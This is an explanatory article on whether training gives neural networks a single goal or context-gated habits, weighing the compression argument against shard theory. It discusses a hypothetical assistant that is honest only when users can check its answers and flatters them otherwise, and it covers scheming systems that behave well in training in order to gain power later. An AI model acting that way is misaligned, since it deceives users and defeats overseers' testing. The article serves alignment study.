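# Context-gated heuristics: how cheaply neural networks encode situation-specific behaviour

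## Two policies that fit the same training data

Context-gated heuristics are rules for acting that a neural network learns in training and applies only in certain situations. They matter to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, because researchers disagree about what kind of motivation training produces. Some expect a capable system to end up with one goal that governs its behaviour everywhere, while others expect something closer to a collection of habits, each with its own trigger. Much of the disagreement depends on how easily a network can detect a situation and switch on a behaviour in response.

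A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Numbers that encode the input go in at one end, each layer combines them using its weights and passes the results on, and an output comes out at the other end (for a language model, a probability for each possible next word). The weights start out random. To train the network, developers choose a loss, a formula that gives a high number when the outputs are far from the desired ones. *Gradient descent* works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, one update is

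θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

and training consists of a great many such updates. Reinforcement learning, in which developers score what the system does, commonly uses the same machinery to make rewarded actions more probable. Nobody writes down the rule that comes out at the end. And unless the developers add a penalty on the weights themselves, L depends only on what the network does on the training examples. Two networks that behave identically there get the same loss, however differently they would behave elsewhere.

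Suppose, then, that developers train an assistant in 1,000 situations and reward it for honest answers. It may have learned the policy "be honest" (a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation). It may also have learned "be honest when feature F is present". Let F be some sign that the user could check the answer. The second policy also has to include something for the remaining cases, so let the assistant tell users what they would like to hear. If F(x) is 1 when the feature is present in situation x and 0 when it is absent, h(x) is the honest answer and p(x) the pleasing one, the two policies are:

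- be honest: h(x)
- be honest when F is present: F(x)·h(x) + (1 − F(x))·p(x)

The graders could check the answer in all 1,000 situations, since otherwise they could hardly have rewarded honesty. F(x) was therefore always 1, the second term was always zero, and both policies score 1,000 out of 1,000. If a user then asks for an opinion of a business plan whose merits will only show in ten years, F(x) is 0, and one assistant gives its real assessment while the other flatters the user.

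If the developers added situations without F and scored those too, the second policy would start to lose points. That is the right thing to do, but it only helps with features that somebody thought of and was able to vary. Any property that stayed constant across the training situations, such as the language, the length of the conversation or the apparent date, could replace F in the formula.

### Features and gates inside real models

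F in the example is realistic, because networks do represent properties of their inputs. A *feature* here is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. A list of 2,000 activations is a point in a space of 2,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern across the list. How far the point lies along the direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A *gate* is a computation that detects a feature and switches a behaviour on or off accordingly. The simplest gate subtracts a threshold from the feature's strength and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it pushes later layers towards the behaviour only when the feature is strong enough.

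The clearest examples concern questions that a model cannot answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of active directions. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and found some directions that were active almost only for names the model could recall facts about, and others that were active almost only for names it could not. When they added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Altering the weights so that no layer could write to that direction cut refusals sharply. Adding the direction also made the model decline a question about a famous player.

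There is reason for some caution, because the added vector was about twice as large as the activations it was added to, and the effects were weaker in two larger models. But the autoencoders came from the base model, before any fine-tuning on when to refuse. This suggests that the detector already existed and that fine-tuning attached a behaviour to it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a "known entities" feature can suppress the refusal. This happens when the model is asked about Michael Jordan, but not when it is asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model asserted, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. The feature can also wrongly suppress the refusal without intervention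 when a name is familiar but the model has no facts to go with it, and the model then makes something up.

Real gates are probably less tidy than the F(x) of the formula. In one small model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) traced the causal effect on refusal to a single feature, out of 32,768 candidates, that writes the opening word of the refusal. That feature was active in every refusal but also in 49% of the wrong answers, so its presence alone did not determine whether the model refused. Declining to name a footballer's birthplace is also far from a motivation. These cases establish that trained networks contain gates, but leave open whether a network would gate honesty or ambition in the same way.

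### What decides when the data do not

The honesty example has two candidate policies, but usually many more functions fit the training data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied a system small enough to count them all, with seven yes-or-no inputs, which make 128 possible input patterns, and one yes-or-no output. They trained networks on 64 of the patterns. The output for each of the other 64 could be either yes or no, so 2⁶⁴ functions, roughly 2 × 10¹⁹, fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance on the unseen patterns. The trained networks did far better than chance when the target function was simple, and the training data cannot explain this, because all 2⁶⁴ functions fit it equally well.

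More testing of the same kind doesn't help either, because the two honesty policies would score the same on another 1,000 checkable questions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that ordinary training pipelines can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data, which usually come from the same source as the training data, but behave very differently in deployment. Its examples come from medical imaging, clinical risk prediction and language processing. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the point as true by definition, because the training objective measures error on one distribution of inputs and so cannot determine performance on another.

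The *inductive bias* of a training process is whatever leads it to one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. A learner needs such a bias to generalise at all, so the term is not a criticism. The bias can come from the network's architecture, the optimiser, the loss, or penalties that developers add. A *simplicity bias* is an inductive bias towards solutions that are simple by some stated measure.

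Mingard and colleagues measured one directly. They filled networks with random weights, without any training, and recorded which function each network happened to compute. Simple functions turned up enormously more often than complex ones. Earlier work had found that the probability P(f) of getting a function f is bounded by roughly

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) is the function's complexity, which they estimated from how well a compression algorithm shortens the list of its outputs. The exponential matters because the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity, about 2^K of them at complexity K. A weak preference for simplicity would drown in the sheer number of complicated alternatives. When the researchers changed the spread of the initial weights so that the preference weakened, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly but generalised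 much worse on simple targets. On very complex targets both versions did badly.

A preference for simple functions does not guarantee that training finds the right answer. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that this preference helps when the truth is simple in a similar sense, and probably hurts when the data are closer to random. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested its limits on more than twenty datasets by letting an outer training loop redesign the activation function, the small non-linear step that each unit of a network applies. For classifying images, the standard design was close to the best they could find. For tables of data and for predicting numerical values, networks that had learned more complex functions did better. Their explanation for the tables is that a small change in the input, such as the day of the week,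 can flip the right answer, and standard networks tend not to learn such jumps.

A gate is a jump of this kind, so "be honest when F is present" may look complex by a measure that penalises abrupt changes in output. Measured by program length, it only adds a condition and a fallback to the honest policy. This is why the definition includes the words "by some stated measure". Simplicity is also only one part of inductive bias. On one set of images, Teney and colleagues found networks that were equally complex by their measure but differed in accuracy, so something else about the design affected the result. The honesty example can't be settled by noting that "be honest" is the shorter phrase, because gradient descent does not operate on the length of English phrases.

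### Why the choice matters

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test an AI system on inputs where bad behaviour would do limited harm, but they need to know how it behaves on inputs where it could cause a loss of human control. They cannot test it on those inputs, watch it fail and try again, as they could with most software, where a wrong guess about generalisation shows up as a bug and somebody fixes it.

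In the honesty example, suppose F is "people could still correct a mistake". F is present in every safe test, because a test without it wouldn't be safe. Developers can simulate F's absence by giving the system a fake opportunity to do damage, but the prediction then depends on the system responding to the simulation as it would to a real opportunity. Carlsmith adds that safe tests get scarcer as systems grow more capable, because more situations contain a dangerous option. A forecast of behaviour in the dangerous cases therefore has to rely on an assumption about which policy training is more likely to produce.

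How alarming this is depends on which of the fitting policies one assumes training will produce. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that so many different goals are compatible with a system's behaviour that training will by default produce unintended ones. But the existence of many fitting policies doesn't show that training will produce a bad one, just as the existence of the 2⁶⁴ functions doesn't show that a network must do badly on unseen patterns. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance. He also notes that a system only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.

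There are two main views of which kind of policy training tends to produce. One is that training favours compact solutions, and that a single goal plus a general ability to plan is the most compact way to do well at many tasks (the compression argument). On this view, the assistant probably ends up with one objective for all situations. That objective could be honesty, or something that merely coincided with honesty in training, such as its graders' approval.

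The other view is shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short account from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that past reinforcement formed and particular contexts activate. On this view, the assistant probably ends up with several such influences, perhaps including "be honest when F is present", and no single objective underlying them all.

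Filan (2023), introducing an interview with the shard theorist Quintin Pope, described the second possibility as "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". A system could also combine the two. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, where a system has something like a slot for its goal and separate machinery for pursuing whatever is in the slot, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of local heuristics and impulses. He suspects that humans are somewhere in between. People can take on an arbitrary new task and reason their way through it, but they also follow "honesty is the best policy" without working out whether honesty will benefit them this time. Messy systems aren't necessarily safe, since humans are partly messy and still capable of seeking power.

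Arguments between the two camps often conflate three separate questions. The first is how much extra capacity a gate requires, meaning how much more a network needs to be honest only when F is present than to be honest throughout. This question is about what a network can represent, so in principle one could answer it by constructing both networks and comparing them, without training either.

Training may or may not find the gate, however easy it is to encode. In the honesty example, F was present all 1,000 times, so checking for F never earned extra reward, and being easy to encode would not by itself push the weights towards the gate. But nothing in the reward pushed against it either, and the computations that gradient descent strengthened may have depended on F from the start. The result also depends on chance. Mingard and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same target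 from 1,000 different random starting points and got many different functions. Finding out whether networks learn the gate therefore requires training them and testing what they do without F.

A gate learned in training may not last. Later training could include situations without F and penalise the flattery. Or the system could become capable enough to notice that it is honest with some users and flatters others, and revise one habit to match the other. It would then matter a good deal whether it became honest with everyone or flattered everyone.

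## The case that compression favours a single goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known statement of the compression argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted to know when training will produce a system that is itself an optimiser, which they define narrowly as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions fits this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because a human designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, but the systems it produces may or may not be.

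The definition concerns internal structure because any behaviour can be described as maximising some objective. A bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective "score 1 for doing what this bottle cap does, and 0 otherwise". Similarly, one could say the assistant from the honesty example has the single objective "be honest when F is present and please the user when it isn't". So the claim that training favours a single goal has to be about what the network stores and uses to choose its actions.

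### Storing a search instead of the answers

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate compression with a network that receives a maze as input and has to output a path through it. If the maze has 10,000 left-or-right turnings, a memorised route takes 10,000 bits, and a route through a longer maze takes more. A program that can find a path through any maze is fairly short, and its length does not grow with the maze. If training selects strongly enough for short descriptions, it might therefore produce a general maze-solver even when the training data contain only one maze.

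The saving is largest where the details vary widely but one high-level strategy works throughout. Chess, Go and shogi have vast numbers of positions, and a search through future moves, guided by heuristics, works well in all of them. A classifier trained on random labels gains nothing, because the labels have no structure to exploit. Hubinger and colleagues name the limited size of the network, along with weight penalties and the bias of the architecture, as a source of pressure towards compact policies. A network with a limited number of weights performs better if it uses them efficiently.

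They also argue from the diversity of situations, using a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Training has P bits of "optimisation power" to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. It can use f(x) of them to build an algorithm that does x bits of optimising for itself at run time, and use the rest to tune the responses to each situation directly. Each situation then receives

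(P − f(x)) / N + x

The tuning has to be divided among N situations, while the run-time search all goes to the situation at hand. If each further bit of search is harder to build than the last, the best value of x satisfies f′(x) = N, the point at which one more bit of search would take N bits of training. Run-time search is therefore barely worth building for ten kinds of situation, but well worth building for a million.

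This argument depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy. If the same few rules work in thousands of situations, as honesty and flattery do in the example, then tuning a rule once improves all of them and there is no reason to divide by N. The model gives a reason to prefer search to a separate answer for each case, but a modest number of reusable habits is a much stronger alternative.

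Hubinger and colleagues are also fairly cautious about real training. They write that a search for the shortest source code might well find an optimiser, but that this is "less clear" for realistic training methods. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that only becomes useful once most of its parts are in place. A penalty on running time also discourages search, because it favours working out good heuristics in advance. They expected many models of the time to be networks of highly tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them. That reason is weaker now that language models often write out long reasoning before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues also note that search is easier to implement when a model can save and recall intermediate results.

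### Wentworth's argument from parameter volume

The argument was applied directly to shard theory in 2022. Alex Turner, one of shard theory's originators, described a thought experiment in which a developer trains a large agent by pressing a reward button whenever its activities make the developer smile, and continues until the agent is generally intelligent. He asked what the agent would value, and guessed that it would have "a spread of situationally-activated computations" that steer towards things that had accompanied reward in the past, such as telling a joke when a person is nearby.

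John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Turner had left out compression. His argument runs as follows:

1. If a network can implement a policy with fewer weights, more of its other weights are free to take any value.
2. More settings of the weights then produce that policy. It fills a larger volume of parameter space (the space of all possible settings), so training is likelier to find it.
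3. Training therefore selects for compactness as well as for reward.
4. A search process with a simple objective is more compact than a large collection of responses to particular cases. Here Wentworth relies on the 2019 paper.
5. The same pressure applies to the objectives, so a small number of simple things should generate the agent's values.

He concluded that we can "probably rule out" Turner's spread of computations. He thought the agent could value any proxy as compact as smiles or button presses, provided that pursuing it earned nearly the maximum reward in training. He also allowed for more than one goal. He roughly estimated that some tens of simple proxies generate human values, and guessed that machine learning would produce fewer.

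The argument from volume is powerful because a policy's volume in weight space shrinks exponentially with the number of weights it constrains. Suppose each weight can take 256 values, and one policy needs exact values for 1,000 weights while another needs them for 1,010. The second policy's volume is smaller by a factor of 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴. If real policies worked like this, a policy that constrained slightly more weights would have almost no chance of being learned.

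The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on treating a policy as a list of weights that must be exactly right, with all other weights irrelevant. Real networks spread their computations over many weights that all matter somewhat. Whether volume tracks simplicity in any familiar sense is a separate problem. Mingard and colleagues measured a preference for simple functions, but the tiny functions they compared included neither a planner nor a bundle of heuristics, so their result doesn't settle the matter.

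The claim that search with simple objectives takes fewer weights than a bundle of heuristics is a conjecture. One participant in the discussion, who initially agreed with Wentworth, wrote that the claim seemed intuitive if a network's complexity resembles program length, but knew of no explicit evidence for it.

The estimate about human values is also a guess, and it concerns what *generates* the values. A few tens of innate drives and a lifetime of learning can produce a person who is patient with children and ruthless at cards, so having few generators is compatible with having many contextual values. Turner made the related objection that humans, the only available example of general intelligence, don't search for a simple objective in every situation.

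### What Wentworth means by search

Turner also objected that constant search would be a bad design. Outside tiny mazes, an agent that searched afresh in every situation would keep running out of time and waste computation it could have saved by storing earlier results. Wentworth answered that the word "search" was misleading people and restated the claim without it. He expects a routine that takes in more or less any goal that could come up in the training environment and works out how to achieve it.

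*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), which Wentworth wrote at about the same time, explains the idea with route-finding. One can plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle by first planning a drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same method for both. Wentworth gives two reasons for expecting generality. Solving a hard problem generally means solving many smaller ones, so a routine that accepts new goals can be reused for each of them, and good performance in training requires different things at different times. He thinks compactness allows only a small number of such routines, and probably just one. People seem to have something similar, since they can work out how to do quite arbitrary jobs they are given.

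On this account, the routine need not enumerate possible actions. It can store solutions to common subproblems, as well as heuristics specific to an environment, as long as they serve many goals there. This makes the proposal more plausible but weakens the original contrast somewhat, because each stored solution takes up weights and applies only in the situations it was made for. Turner replied that this was roughly what he had meant by contextually activated computations, apart from some differences over when the routines would be independent of the goal.

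The participant who agreed with Wentworth added the caveat that search with simple objectives should emerge only from training on a very wide range of tasks. An agent trained only to make someone smile gains little from being able to solve problems in general, so Turner's picture is more likely to apply to it. Present-day language models largely meet the condition of broad training, since they train on an enormous variety of text and tasks. But the caveat means that finding context-bound habits in an agent that has only played one game isn't much evidence against Wentworth.

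The same participant soon withdrew the agreement, arguing in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that replacing a policy with a search for the policy shortens the program but uses time and memory every time the search runs. This wouldn't matter with unlimited computation, but a network has a fixed amount, and searching leaves less of it for running a better policy directly. The participant concludes that gradient descent does not select for short descriptions nearly strongly enough to make up for this. The objection applies to search specifically and doesn't rule out other kinds of internal optimisation. It also rests on reasoning about time and memory, not on measurements of trained networks. *Searching for Search* concedes that we have "very little idea" what kinds of algorithm to expect neural networks to learn, which seems a fair description of the evidence on both sides.

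### How much simpler is one goal than another?

Even if training favours simple goals, this only matters if the differences in simplicity are large enough. Carlsmith tried to estimate these differences in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which is about schemers, systems that behave well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Some people expect schemers because almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could select a very simple one.

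Carlsmith complains that such arguments are often vague about what simplicity means. It can mean the length of a program that reproduces what the network does, but that length depends on the programming language. It can also mean the number of weights the network uses, which he prefers because weights are a resource that training has to work with. Some writers call a hypothesis simple merely because it has a high prior probability, but then "training prefers simple goals" is true by definition and predicts nothing.

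He estimates how many weights a complicated goal like honesty could take up. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this kind, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes about a million weights on average. A goal that needed only one weight would free 999,999 weights, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this overstates the saving, because a capable model has to understand honesty anyway, and even a schemer needs the concept to fake it. The relevant quantity is therefore the number of extra weights needed to direct behaviour towards a concept the model already represents. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a thousand trillion. Fifty bits are enough to give each one its own label, so at one weight per bit, pointing at a goal of average complexity takes at most about 50 more weights than pointing at the simplest one. That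 is one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith doesn't much trust the details of this picture, but he concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals and that the advantage may be quite small.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on why simplicity matters. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees weights for other uses, and 50 spare weights in a trillion make almost no difference. But under Wentworth's volume argument, 50 additional bits make a policy rarer by a factor of 2⁵⁰, regardless of the network's size.

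Carlsmith points out that if selection for simple goals were strong enough for such small differences to decide the outcome, training should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were "maximise hydrogen", a model trained only to collect gold coins would end up trying to maximise hydrogen. He is sceptical of this, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path that training takes. Stories about misaligned systems usually involve goals with some visible connection to the training, which suggests that the people telling them don't believe in such strong selection either.

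There is another reason to doubt that the bias towards simplicity carries over from beliefs to goals. If networks are biased towards simple patterns because real patterns tend to be simple, the bias helps them predict the world. But a goal can't be accurate unless there are moral facts for it to match. Carlsmith compares training that is still biased towards simple goals to a person who favours a simpler morality while believing that no morality is objectively correct. Training could have this bias if it applied to everything in the network, but that would need to be shown.

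### From one problem-solver to a few fixed goals

Suppose Wentworth is right that training produces one compact, general problem-solving routine. The routine takes its goal as an input, and that input keeps changing during any hard task. On a drive to Seattle, for example, the goal might change from reaching Seattle to reaching Sacramento to reaching the next petrol station. Something else in the network has to supply these goals. It could be a single fixed objective, or it could select different objectives in different situations. The routine would work equally well with either, so its compactness can't show that the goals are few or fixed.

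Wentworth fills this gap by applying compression a second time, to the goals themselves. That argument works against a long list of separately memorised goals, but as shard theorists reply, it is much less clear that it works against a short rule that derives a goal from the situation. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they are assuming search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

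Their discussion of proxies even gives a reason to expect several goals. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans care about food, companionship and avoiding pain, among other things. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly avoids this computation. In complex environments, proxies avoid more computation and there are more of them to choose from. The example doesn't show that motivation depends on context, because these drives could operate in every situation, but it does count against expecting a single goal.

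Training could also gradually remove goals from a mixture. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins and ends up wanting both reward and gold things in general. If gold cupcakes then distract it from the coins, it loses reward, and training weakens its desire for gold things. If two motivations earn the same reward, a slight bias towards one might gradually make it dominant. He still finds mixed motivations fairly plausible. The cupcakes weaken the desire for gold things only if they appear in training, and a motivation that never loses reward isn't weakened in this way.

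This case is easier to make if the goal is a separate component. Carlsmith describes a toy analysis that adds the complexities of a system's world model, optimisation procedure and goal, so that one can vary the goal and hold the rest constant. That presupposes what he calls clean goal-directedness. In a messy system, where motives and skills are part of the same tangle of heuristics, there may be no separate goal whose length one could measure. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally able people who apply to work on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other is an animal-rights advocate who wants to donate the wages. The advocate will probably do the job worse despite trying hard, because compassion affects what he notices and how firmly he handles the animals.

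Whether training produces clean or messy systems depends on what it requires. A wide variety of environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, as Wentworth says, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours habits. Carlsmith suggests that a bond trader with the right instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in another market. He expects even somewhat superhuman systems to remain partly messy, because their resources and training will still be limited.

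*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither observing an agent's behaviour nor probing its internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. If this is right, whether a system has one goal or many may depend on how one chooses to describe it. One can still ask what an assistant does when F is absent, and how many weights it takes to make that behaviour depend on F.

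## The case that a contextual gate costs little

Shard theorists think a network needs very few weights to make a behaviour depend on a feature. Their theory began as an account of people, in a 2022 post on human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. CHAI summarises it with the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward system, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. Researchers call this step credit assignment. Those thoughts are then more likely to recur in similar situations. A shard is an influence on decisions that forms in this way.

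Shards can start out very simple. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the theory, describes one that makes a child reach for a bright red disk in the centre of its view, because reaching once got a lollipop into its mouth. Each time reaching works again, the computation gets stronger. If loud crying happens to bring a lollipop close enough to see, credit assignment strengthens the crying too, and the two computations link into a longer routine that responds to more situations.

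Pope and Turner also describe a baby with a "juice-shard", which becomes active in situations like those where the baby has drunk juice before. The shard influences the baby's general ability to plan in ways that led to juice in the past, for example by bringing a memory of juice to mind, but it does no planning of its own. They call this influence bidding for plans, and they estimate that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a thermostat is. The same baby may have shards for toys and for company, and may waver between a bottle and an interesting visitor.

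Turner expects AI agents to learn computations of the same form, such as "if near a person, then tell a joke". He also doubts that an agent's values would all concern familiar quantities like the number of happy people, and gives stranger examples, such as how many times the agent has to look at a cube in a blue room.

The word "shard" covers everything from a reflex to something close to an agent. At the end of 2022, shard theory still had no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a trained network. This makes the theory hard to test, but the question of cost is easier because every version includes a gate, a computation that detects a context and changes behaviour as a result.

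### Counting the weights in one gate

Take a language model whose layers pass along a list of d activations, with each layer reading the list and adding something to it. Hidden units do much of this work, and each of them computes a single number. If x is the list, one hidden unit does the following:

z = max(0, w·x + b)

x ← x + z·v

The vector w holds d input weights, one for each activation. The product w·x is the sum of each activation times its weight, and it measures how far x lies in the direction w. The bias b is a single number that sets the threshold. If b is −3, for example, the unit outputs zero until w·x exceeds 3. The d output weights in v determine what the unit adds to the list once it is active.

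The unit therefore has 2d + 1 parameters. In a model with 8 billion parameters, d is typically 4,096, so the unit has 8,193 parameters, or about one millionth of the total. If half of the model's parameters were in units like this, it would have about 490,000 units, and one gate would use one of them. Many recent models have units with a second set of input weights, which raises the number of parameters per unit to about 12,000 but doesn't change the argument.

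In Turner's example, w would be the direction that represents a nearby person, and v a direction that makes later layers produce a joke. The honesty example needs a switch between two behaviours, but one gate can do that as well, because

F·h + (1 − F)·p = p + F·(h − p)

If h and p are the directions that lead to honest and pleasing answers, the network can push towards p by default and use the gate to add h − p when F is present.

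A single unit's output keeps growing as the feature gets stronger, so it isn't a perfect switch. A second unit with the same input weights, a slightly higher threshold and the opposite output weights can cancel further growth. The pair uses 16,386 parameters, still only about two millionths of the model.

Gating accounts for only about half of a single unit's parameters. Even a network that always pushed its activations towards honesty would have to store the direction of the push, which takes d numbers. Making the push depend on F adds the input weights and the threshold, or 4,097 parameters.

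Developers add something very similar when they fine-tune a model with a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small trainable addition to a weight matrix. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a matrix W. A rank-1 adapter leaves W as it is and adds the product of a column of numbers B and a row of numbers A:

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(A·x)

The adapter adds B in proportion to A·x, which measures how far the input lies along the direction A. If the input has no component in that direction, the adapter does nothing. For a square matrix, the adapter has 2d = 8,192 parameters, one fewer than the hidden unit, because it has no threshold. Without a threshold, it works more like a dimmer than a switch, though later layers can supply the cut-off.

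The same 8,192 parameters can also change behaviour on every input. This happens if all inputs lie about equally far along the direction A, because the adapter then adds nearly the same vector to each. Since both changes use the same number of parameters, parameter count does not favour the general change over the contextual one in training. Researchers have trained adapters this small on harmful data to see which change results.

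### Picking out a feature that already exists

If the network already represents the feature, the gate only has to pick out an existing direction rather than specify 4,096 arbitrary numbers. If the network represents 100,000 features, 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Identifying two features for a gate that requires both at once, say that a person is nearby and looks bored, takes 33 bits, because there are about 5 billion possible pairs. The two-feature gate needs no additional weights, because one unit can read the sum of the two directions and have a threshold that neither feature reaches alone.

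A complete gate might take 42 bits to describe: 17 for the trigger, 17 for the behaviour (if that is also one of 100,000 directions) and perhaps 8 for the threshold. Storing the same gate as 8,193 weights of 16 bits each takes 131,088 bits, about 3,000 times as many. The shorter description presupposes a catalogue of the network's features, which gradient descent lacks, so training has to adjust thousands of input weights until they point in the right direction. That direction only has to be roughly right, so the effective number of bits is presumably somewhere between the two figures.

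Shard theorists have a reason to expect the features to exist already. They think most shards concern concepts in the agent's world model, so the juice-shard is about juice rather than a particular pattern of sensations. In his interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Pope argues that brains and language models both get most of their cognition from learning to predict their input, and that a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning then directs it. If he is right, the network can already recognise a bored person and tell a joke, and reward only has to connect the two. The directions for unknown names in Gemma are consistent with this, since they existed before the model learned when to refuse.

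The gate's 42 bits are close to Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits for goals, so anyone who considers his figure negligible should consider the gate's negligible too. But under Wentworth's volume argument, a policy with one particular gate would be about four trillion (2⁴²) times rarer than the same policy without it.

This argument covers only one of many possible gates. Seventeen of the bits specify which feature the gate responds to. Adding up the volumes of the policies for all 100,000 features recovers nearly all the volume lost to those 17 bits, and adding up over behaviours does the same for the 17 bits that specify the behaviour. In the honesty example, the gate must leave the training score unchanged, so F must have been present in all 1,000 training situations. If 1,000 of the 100,000 features qualify, all the gated policies together take up a little under 1% of the volume of plain honesty,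 ignoring the threshold.

The figure of 1,000 is invented, and the calculation is subject to all the doubts about treating volume as a count of bits. But it suggests that, under the volume argument, even a strong bias towards simplicity would favour plain honesty by a factor of only one or two hundred, and by less if the training situations were more alike.

### The length of a conditional policy

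A similar argument works for programs in general. Let K(P) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a policy P, in some given language. Let K(P2 | P1) be the length of the shortest program that computes P2 when it can use P1 for free. Then

K(if F then P1, else P2) ≤ K(F) + K(P1) + K(P2 | P1) + c

This bound holds because we can join the shortest programs for the three parts and add code that checks F and runs the right policy. The constant c is the length of the added code, which doesn't depend on F, P1 or P2. A shorter program may exist, but the shortest one can't be longer than this.

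The complexity of a gated policy depends heavily on the term K(P2 | P1). Honest and flattering answers to a question about a business plan require mostly the same abilities, such as understanding the plan and writing good English. A tactful honest answer even requires some idea of what the user hopes to hear. Given the honest policy, the flattering one may need little more than an instruction to use different information that is already available. If P1 is playing chess and P2 is filling in tax returns, the term is much larger. But an agent with a single goal would also need both skills to do both jobs, so the gate isn't responsible for this added complexity.

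The conditional policy can even be shorter than P1 alone, because an exception can exclude hard cases that a universal rule has to handle. For example, honest advice about how a business will do in ten years requires a real attempt at a forecast, but an assistant that flatters whenever the user can't check the answer doesn't need to be able to forecast.

The bound is weak because its constant depends on the programming language, and in an awkward language the constant could easily exceed the few dozen bits at issue here. The bound does show that adding a condition never requires rewriting the whole policy, and that the lengths of the parts add instead of multiplying. Counting weights is a more informative way to measure how much a condition adds to an actual network, because there the "if" is a hidden unit or two.

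### A planner with changing goals

Wentworth could accept all of this about jokes and still argue that a capable agent plans, and that a fixed objective is the most compact thing to give its planner. One reply to him in the 2022 discussion applied his reasoning to the objective itself.

Wentworth expects a planner because a method for generating plans is shorter than a list of plans. The method takes in the situation, the agent's beliefs and an objective, and produces a plan. According to the reply, the agent could store its objectives in the same way, using a generator that takes in the situation and the agent's beliefs and produces objectives for the planner. These would probably resemble whatever earned reward in similar situations during training. The result is fairly close to Turner's picture, although by the reply's own account it involves more sophisticated cognition than people usually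 associate with contextual heuristics. If the argument is right, a preference for simplicity is no reason to expect goals that ignore context.

The reply initially made a stronger claim, that the generator is simpler than fixed objectives. When another participant asked why, the answer was that a generator is simpler than memorising each goal individually. That is true, but Wentworth had proposed a small number of fixed objectives, not a memorised list. A generator that responds to the situation usually needs at least one gate that those objectives don't, so the stronger claim doesn't hold in general. The weaker claim, that the generator is only slightly more complex, seems right to the extent that the estimates above are right.

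The generator can be shorter than a single objective when no simple objective earns high reward everywhere. Suppose the developer smiles at jokes over lunch and at silence during phone calls. "Jokes at lunch, silence during calls" is a short rule, while a single objective that produces both requires some understanding of what pleases the developer. But a capable agent probably has that concept anyway, and pointing to it might take only 17 bits. Better world models therefore shorten the descriptions of both gates and broad goals, though shard theorists tend to mention the effect on broad goals less often.

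One participant in the discussion doubted that a generator of goals was any different from a goal. An agent that wants to win will aim for checkmate in chess and for outscoring the other side in football, so it seems natural to say that it has one goal, winning, which takes a different form in each game. Another participant insisted in reply that this confuses two kinds of thing, because a generator of goals is not itself a goal, just as a search procedure is not a plan and a language model is not a collection of sentences.

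The sceptic then asked whether one could run the generator on many situations, record the objectives it produced, and summarise what the agent was trying to do in all of them. The respondent agreed that this was possible, just as one can compute statistics on a language model's output, but denied that it would turn the generator into a goal. The sceptic concluded that they had mostly been using different words for the same thing.

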